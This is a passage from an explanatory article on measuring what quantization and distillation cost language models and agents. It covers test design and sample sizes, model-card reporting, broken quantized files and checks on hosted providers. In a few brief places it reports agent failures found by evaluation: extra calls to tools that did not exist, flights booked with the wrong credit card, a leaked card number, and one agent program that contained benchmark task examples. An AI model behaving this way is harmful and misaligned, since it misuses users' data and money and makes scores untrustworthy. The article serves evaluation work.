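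Harder questions can produce more flips. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026), reusing stored results instead of recomputing them flipped the correctness of 20 of 200 answers to difficult science questions, though the totals were almost equal (93 and 95 right). This 10% flip rate is as high as the one in the sample-size example, even though nothing was compressed. No answers changed with 32-bit arithmetic.

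Noise that causes as many gains as losses does not bias McNemar's test, but it adds flips, so testers need more tasks to detect a difference. A failure that appears only in the compressed agent's run may disappear when testers restart the server.

### A plan for one customer-service agent

Suppose a shop wants to replace its 16-bit customer-service agent with a 4-bit version. About 1% of its customers write in Portuguese, and the agent can issue refunds. The numbers below were chosen for this example, assuming that 10% of outcomes flip.

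| Part of the test | Tasks | Runs | Loss to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 points |
| Requests in Portuguese | 300 | 600 | 6 points |
| Refund requests that the shop's rules forbid | 300 | 600 | 6 points |
| Requests after a very long conversation | 300 | 600 | 6 points |
| Refund tool that pays but returns an error | 300 | 600 | 6 points |
| Original against itself, on ordinary requests | 500 of the 2,000 | 500 | – |

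The shop accepts the 4-bit agent only if the lower end of the 90% interval stays above the limit in all five comparisons. Because the agent must pass all five, the shop does not need to correct for multiple tests to avoid accepting a bad agent, but a good agent may fail by chance. A 4-bit agent exactly as good as the original would have about an 88% chance of passing the comparison on ordinary requests, a 95% chance of passing each of the other four, and about a 72% chance of passing all five.

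The limits for the small groups are loose because 300 tasks are too few for tighter ones. A 2-point limit would require nine times as many tasks. Since these groups are oversampled, the shop should not pool them with the ordinary requests.

Duplicate refunds need a separate error budget, which might be zero. But if an agent issues no duplicate refunds in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 / 300, a standard approximation for the upper 95% limit). Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no duplicates. If the original model also issues duplicate refunds, the problem predates compression, and the shop should fix the refund tool.

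Both agents need the same instructions, tools, starting databases, task order, token limits, serving software and hardware. The same full-precision model should play the customer for both. Even the wording of a prompt can change the score. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, three wordings of the same exam questions gave scores 2 to 10 points apart, though some of that difference was chance because each score came from only 50 questions.

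The tests should use the same caching settings the shop will use, and each full pass through the tasks should start on a fresh server. Turning caching off would make the runs easier to repeat, but in Patodiya's tests it tripled the time per request. If the shop wants to know whether the number of bits caused a loss, it also needs a second 4-bit copy, like the one Lyu and colleagues used.

**What to log.** For every task, the shop should save both models' outcomes, because McNemar's test needs them paired by task. It should also save the full conversation, every tool call and error, the number of tokens and turns, and the time taken. The log should include the software versions, the cache settings and, if the software reports it, the number of tokens the server took from its cache. Saving the tool errors lets the shop recalculate success under smaller error budgets without new runs.

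**When to adjust the number of tasks.** After the first 200 ordinary tasks, the shop can count the flips without looking at which agent won them. If 20% flip instead of 10%, the shop can reliably detect only a loss of 2.8 points or more with its 2,000 tasks, and it will need 3,920 to detect a loss of 2 points. That rate is plausible because Lyu and colleagues saw about 20% of outcomes change when they replaced a single action.

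The 500 repeat runs measure the background flip rate to within about 2.6 points. They would reliably reveal a bias in the test program only if the bias were at least 4 points.

### The cost, and cheaper checks to run first

The plan takes 6,900 runs, or 230 hours of processor time if each run uses two minutes. Writing the tasks may cost more than the computing, since 3,200 tasks with automatic checks would take about 270 hours at five minutes each. But the shop can reuse them, and if nothing else in its system has changed, testing another compressed version takes only 3,200 new runs.

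Several cheaper checks could rule out a bad version, or a bad test, within a day:

1. **Read about 50 scored conversations.** Patodiya's first scoring program marked 13–37% of answers wrong only because of their format, which inflated the number of correctness flips about fourfold.
2. **Save a conversation partway through, restore it, and continue with the same model.** The result should match the uninterrupted run if the settings are deterministic. Lyu and colleagues did this at 924 points, and every outcome matched.
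3. **Replay recorded conversations through both agents.** Large differences in next-token probabilities or tool calls can eliminate a badly damaged version, though small ones do not show that an agent is safe.
4. **Run the four special groups before the ordinary requests.** If the 4-bit agent clearly fails one of them, the shop can save the other 4,500 runs. Stopping early to reject an agent cannot lead the shop to accept a bad one, but stopping early to accept it could.

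Kübler and colleagues suggest saving runs another way, by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with slightly random answers and removed questions that it always got right or always got wrong. This cut one test from 12,032 questions to 6,807 but kept 86–89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. For the shop, ten runs of 2,000 tasks would take 20,000 runs and save about 870 each time it tested a compressed agent, so the method would reduce the total number of runs only after more than 20 versions. It makes more sense for a company that tests new compressed models every week.

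## What papers, model cards and leaderboards leave out

People who choose a compressed model often see only one or two results, and much depends on which ones. Here are four ways to report what the quantization method QuantVLA did to the robot model GR00T N1.5:

| Result | Change from the original |
|---|---|
| Worst suite of LIBERO-plus | −12.3 points |
| All of LIBERO-plus | −4.2 |
| LIBERO, 2,000 rollouts | −0.2 |
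| LIBERO, 200 rollouts | +1.5 |

QuantVLA's developers published the last figure, and Bukhari and colleagues measured the other three. Averaging, easier tasks and a small sample make the loss look like a gain. The developers had not tested the altered tasks, so they had no results from them to hide.

Scoring only the outcome can also hide a failure, as it did with the 4-bit Gemma agent's extra calls to tools it did not have.

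A weak baseline can also hide a new method's failure to beat a simpler one. The paper on QVLA, another method for robot models, reports that its 4-bit OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.7% of LIBERO rollouts, compared with 92.5% for AWQ. Bukhari and colleagues quantized the same layers with AWQ and got 96.6%. Their setup was slightly different, but the original model scored about the same in both (97.5% and 97.1%), so the setup probably doesn't explain the 4-point gap between the two AWQ results.

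### An audit of four robot-model releases

Bukhari and colleagues also checked what readers could verify from the public releases of four quantization methods for robot models, as of October 2026. Three of the releases only simulate quantization, meaning the software rounds the weights but still stores them and computes with them at higher precision. A simulation can show whether rounding makes the robot fail more often, but not how much time or memory real 4-bit weights would save.

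| Release | Did it run? | Did it match the paper? | Could they time it? | Difference from the version in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActQuant | Yes | Yes, within 0.3 points on LIBERO | Yes | None found in the results, but the model cards name the wrong starting model |
| QuantVLA | Yes, on GR00T | No, the 1.5-point gain did not recur | No | The paper also covers π0.5, but the code does not |
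| QVLA | After repairs | No | No | The code chooses bits by a different measure from the paper's |
| HoloQ-VLA | Inspected only | – | No | The π0.5 release quantizes 252 layers instead of 414 |

ActQuant was the only release Bukhari and colleagues could time, and its low-bit versions of π0.5 took 25–37% longer per call than the 16-bit original on the same engine. ActQuant's developers had reported a speed-up of up to 1.5 times, but for a different robot model. They also compared their own engine with PyTorch, a general-purpose library, so their result mixes the effect of fewer bits with the effect of the engine. In Bukhari and colleagues' tests, changing only the engine altered the speed of the unquantized π0.5 by a factor of 2.1.

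The number of bits is a poor guide to speed because the quantized layers may account for little of the running time. One call to the official π0.5 took 130.5 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre processor, and the layers that these methods quantize took only 11.0 milliseconds of that. If those layers took no time, the call would be 130.5 / 119.5 = 1.09 times as fast. Speed also depends on the hardware. Some 4-bit versions ran 4–14% faster than the original on the smaller L4 processor, but all of them were slower on the Jetson AGX Thor, which is built for robots, in one case by a factor of 1.9.

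### What distillation papers report

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues that most distillation research does not state what the student loses. Researchers show that the student nearly matches the teacher on a main score, and readers infer that it has also kept the abilities that make the score trustworthy. Wang calls this the retention assumption. Dutta and colleagues criticized a very similar assumption in compression research.

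Wang sorts the possible losses into nine kinds. Some are familiar from the experiments on flips, rare cases and rollouts. Others are easier to overlook:

- **Calibration:** whether the student's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it declines to answer when it should.
- **Privacy:** whether the student reveals which examples were in the training data.
- **Use of sources:** whether the student still picks the right evidence and cites it correctly.

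Wang's best example is a study that tested distilled code models on programs altered in ways that should not change the answer. It found differences of up to 62% between student and teacher behaviour that accuracy scores did not reveal. That figure is the worst case, so a large hidden loss is possible but not necessarily typical.

The evidence that these losses occur is much stronger than the evidence that most papers omit them. Wang offers a checklist of 50 papers and says that it is not a systematic review. Only two entries are labeled as evidence of retained performance. Many of the rest are about a particular loss, and some are not about distillation. The list therefore shows that researchers know how to measure these losses, but not how often papers omit them.

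Wang proposes that each paper include a short "Distillation Loss Statement" covering eight items:

1. the intended use
2. the main score
3. the other abilities that matter for that use
4. what the developers did to preserve them
5. the difficult cases on which they tested them
6. the losses they found, and those they did not measure
7. the losses they accept, and why
8. what users should conclude

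Xie and colleagues trained a small student model off-policy from larger teachers. It learned the agent tasks almost perfectly but got worse at other kinds of test. A loss statement would present both results together. It might also include a reason the decline is acceptable, such as that the student will only query databases, or a warning against using it for anything else.

Wang sets no limits on acceptable losses, since a gap in calibration that is harmless in a toy classifier could be dangerous in a medical assistant. Some differences are also deliberate, as when a student refuses fewer harmless requests than its teacher. But because developers decide which abilities matter, they can choose the ones their student kept, and two statements about similar students may have no test in common. The sixth item, a list of what nobody measured, may be the most useful because a developer can write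 it without running anything.

### Nine model cards

A model card is a page that a developer publishes with a model to describe its use, training and test results. Cards for compressed models vary widely, even in a small convenience sample of nine. Four come from the companies Qwen, Google (*Gemma 3 QAT Models*), NVIDIA (*Kimi-K2-Thinking*) and Red Hat AI, whose card is reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI. Google's evidence is in a post that accompanied the release. The other five cards are for third-party versions of Qwen models, one of them distilled. FP8 and BF16 in these documents are 8-bit and 16-bit number formats.

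| Release | Precision | Evidence about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, by Qwen | 8-bit | Results "nearly identical" to the original's |
| Gemma 3, by Google | 4-bit | A 54% smaller loss in perplexity |
| Qwen3.5-397B, by Red Hat AI | 8-bit, with a list of layers left at full precision | Comparison with the original on several tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, hosted by NVIDIA | 4-bit | Savings in time and memory called "lossless" |
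| Qwen3.8-27B, by vrfai | 8-bit | Its own results, and the original's with a warning |
| Qwen3.8-27B, feed-forward layers only | 8-bit | KL divergence and perplexity relative to the original |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "FP8-dynamic" | 8-bit | No tests yet, and a pointer to Red Hat AI's results |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 8-bit and 4-bit | 200 mathematics problems, with a standard error |
| Qwen3.8 27B Opus Distill v2 | 8-bit | Both precisions under one protocol, with a standard error |

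The specific tests named in the table are averages over ordinary text or familiar questions, so their scores would not reveal damage in one language, on unfamiliar inputs or in an agent's actions. Some cards do report agent scores. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Instruct* card lists 70.6% on the τ²-bench retail tasks, averaged over four attempts, and 65.8% on a set of real programming problems, but it gives the method of collecting the evaluation data as "Undisclosed".

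Some of the companies' descriptions are hard to interpret. Google trained Gemma 3 for about 5,000 steps with simulated low precision, using the original model's probabilities as targets, and reports that this reduced the increase in perplexity from 4-bit quantization by 54%. The increase could have fallen from 1.0 to 0.46 or from 0.10 to 0.046. "Lossless" is also ambiguous, because it could mean either of two standards that Helcig and colleagues defined, one for accuracy and a stricter one for the choice of tokens.

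Some third-party cards are better. vrfai copies the benchmark tables from Qwen's card but warns that Qwen measured the scores on the original weights, not the quantized ones. Without that warning, readers would assume the scores were for the version they were about to download. The publisher of the ["FP8-dynamic" version](FriendliAI) says that nobody has evaluated it.

Two model cards show how to make the comparison fair. One, reproduced by FriendliAI, covers the version with only its feed-forward layers quantized. Its publisher noticed that the official 8-bit release had to run with 16-bit activations on the test hardware, while the new version used 8-bit activations. A direct comparison would have favored the official release, so the card gives results for both versions in both modes. FriendliAI's card for the distilled model, *Qwen3.8 27B Opus Distill v2 FP8*, reports that the 8-bit version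 scores 0.1 to 0.6 points below the 16-bit version on three question sets, with a standard error of about 2 points. Both are versions of the same distilled model, so these figures measure the effect of quantization, not distillation.

Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-fp8* page gives scores of 95.0% for the original, 96.5% for the 8-bit version and 96.0% for the 4-bit version. It also gives average answer length, which would show if a model had begun to ramble. But the original got only 10 of the 200 problems wrong, and if we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-bit version's change in score still includes a loss of about 2.5 points.

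### Files that do not work

Some compressed models fail so badly that almost any test would show it. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. The files, 291 of which were quantized, were versions of 35 models that can write code. Neither the files nor the library's pages recorded a test of whether the files worked.

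Seven files solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. All seven were among the 48 files that stored small models (up to 4 billion weights) at roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight. They produced text at normal speed without crashing or refusing, so a user might have blamed the model or the prompt.

Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the original weights, and every weight matched, so the files were exactly what the library's method produces. That method quantizes without calibration data. When Patodiya added calibration data for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, its scores at three levels of precision rose from zero to between 76 and 113 of the 164 tasks. The same method without calibration had left a smaller model from the same family working, so no one could have predicted the failure from the method's name alone.

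A screen of 15 tasks found all seven files. It takes about 30 seconds of text generation per file, or two and a half hours for the whole collection. Patodiya then tested 66 of the files that had passed and found none that failed completely. A screen this short can't detect a loss of a few points. Comparing versions of a model with each other also misses a model that is poor at every precision, such as deepseek-coder-1.3B, whose 12 versions, including the 16-bit one, all scored between 1 and 6 out of 15.

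### Hosted models with the same name

Many people use a model through a provider that runs it instead of downloading it, and for an open model they can often choose among a dozen providers. Two providers may use the same model name for different precisions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers, could by default serve different quantizations under one name.

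*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early way to check whether a provider's model matches a trusted copy. A tester sends the same prompts to both, about ten times each, and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the provider's answers match the trusted copy's less often than the copy's answers match each other, the two models are probably different. In summer 2024, this test flagged 11 of 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, for less than a dollar each. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would flag one or two.

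The test detects any change in the answers, including changes caused by a hidden watermark or further training, but does not show whether the change does harm. *DiFR* (2025) makes the same point about five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Three of them differed more from a 16-bit reference than the other two, but harmless differences in how the software formats a conversation could explain this.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, checks whether providers' versions can use tools. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from its own service. One measure is how well the two agree on when to call a tool, and the other is the share of calls in a valid format. These are some of the results for Kimi K2 0905 from November 2025:

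| Provider or software | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| vLLM (open-source software) | 80% or more | 76.0% |

Moonshot AI also compared repeated runs of its own service. Agreement averaged 84% and never fell below 82.7%, and Moonshot set the passing mark at 80%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores for Groq and Nebius. Both measures are necessary because Groq's calls were all valid but often came at different times from the official model's.

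These gaps seem to come from software problems rather than quantization. Several providers had about 72–73% of calls in a valid format, close to the results for two standard open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, which suggests a common cause. Moonshot AI's advice to providers fits that explanation: update their software, correct the labels on earlier tool calls, and force the output into the required format. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traces many other odd scores to wrong sampling settings. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends copies of the model with a corrected conversation format.

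Evidence that precision itself matters is weaker. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B. The six sold as 8-bit or "turbo" versions scored an average of 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit ones on one mathematics test and 9.0 points lower on a second. But the second test has only 30 problems, and the paper gives the range of scores on it as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. It is plausible that lower precision reduces scores, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

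Moonshot AI's newer checks include long mathematics answers to catch quantization damage that short tests miss. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting both each provider's average difference from the reference on short requests and its most extreme differences over repeated long answers. A provider with a small average difference could still fail badly on an occasional run.

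### What leaderboards record

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard keeps a fuller record. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. Their software saves every request to a model, each full rollout, token counts and costs. The public leaderboard plots accuracy against cost, and anyone can download the rollouts.

The researchers then had a language model search the logs for specific behaviours. On two of the benchmarks, agents almost always made at least one failed tool call, even when they completed the task successfully. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's card number both score zero on a benchmark that measures only outcomes.

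The logs also showed that one agent program for a customer-service benchmark included examples from the benchmark's own tasks, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded its results. But even complete logs cannot show a hosted model's numerical precision unless the provider discloses it.

Other leaderboards report speed and quality separately. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B300 · Precision comparison* lists a price of $0.35 per million tokens at 8 bits and $0.43 at 16 bits, and refers readers to another page for the effect on quality. To cancel that saving, answers at 8 bits would have to be 23% longer, which is unlikely.

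### The case for short reports

Developers have good reason not to test everything, because testing takes a lot of processor time. The test plan for a shop's customer-service agent needed 3,200 new runs for each compressed version, or about 107 hours of processor time. Running it on all 291 quantized files in Patodiya's collection would take about 31,000 hours. Moonshot AI's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on 16 processors for a single provider.

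A developer also cannot know every way a model will be used. One customer may need results for Portuguese and another for 100,000-token contracts, and both would be irrelevant to a third who wants short English summaries. A few common tests at least let readers compare models, which would be harder if each developer chose different slices. Wang accepts that a narrow, low-risk use may need only a brief statement.

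These arguments justify leaving out expensive tests, but some of the missing information is easy to report. A developer already knows the precision of the weights, activations and key-value cache, which version of the model produced each score, and how many questions the test had. Adding those facts, and a line on what nobody tested, would take a few sentences.

### What existing logs could add

Developers who have already tested both models can often calculate much of the rest without running either one again.

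| Missing item | What the logs must contain |
|---|---|
| Answer flips and an interval for the change | Each model's result on every item |
| Results by language, topic or length | The inputs, which testers can sort afterwards |
| Success under a smaller error budget | Every failed tool call |
| Longer answers or extra steps | Tokens, turns and time for each item |
| Refusals and repeated text | The full outputs |

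If the publisher of the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next comparison saved the answers and used the same 200 problems for each version, counting the flips would give a narrower interval than the three separate scores do. Jang and colleagues likewise used old logs to recalculate the Gemma agents' success under smaller error budgets.

Sorting old results can't make up for missing data. If only ten of the saved conversations are in Portuguese, that is too few however they are analyzed, and subsets chosen after seeing the results need to be tested again on new data. Logs also can't show how a model handles inputs it never received, so testing unfamiliar inputs, deliberately inserted mistakes and takeovers by the original model requires new runs. Comparing the two models' choices in situations the compressed model reached takes less computation, because it needs only one response from the original at each saved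 step.
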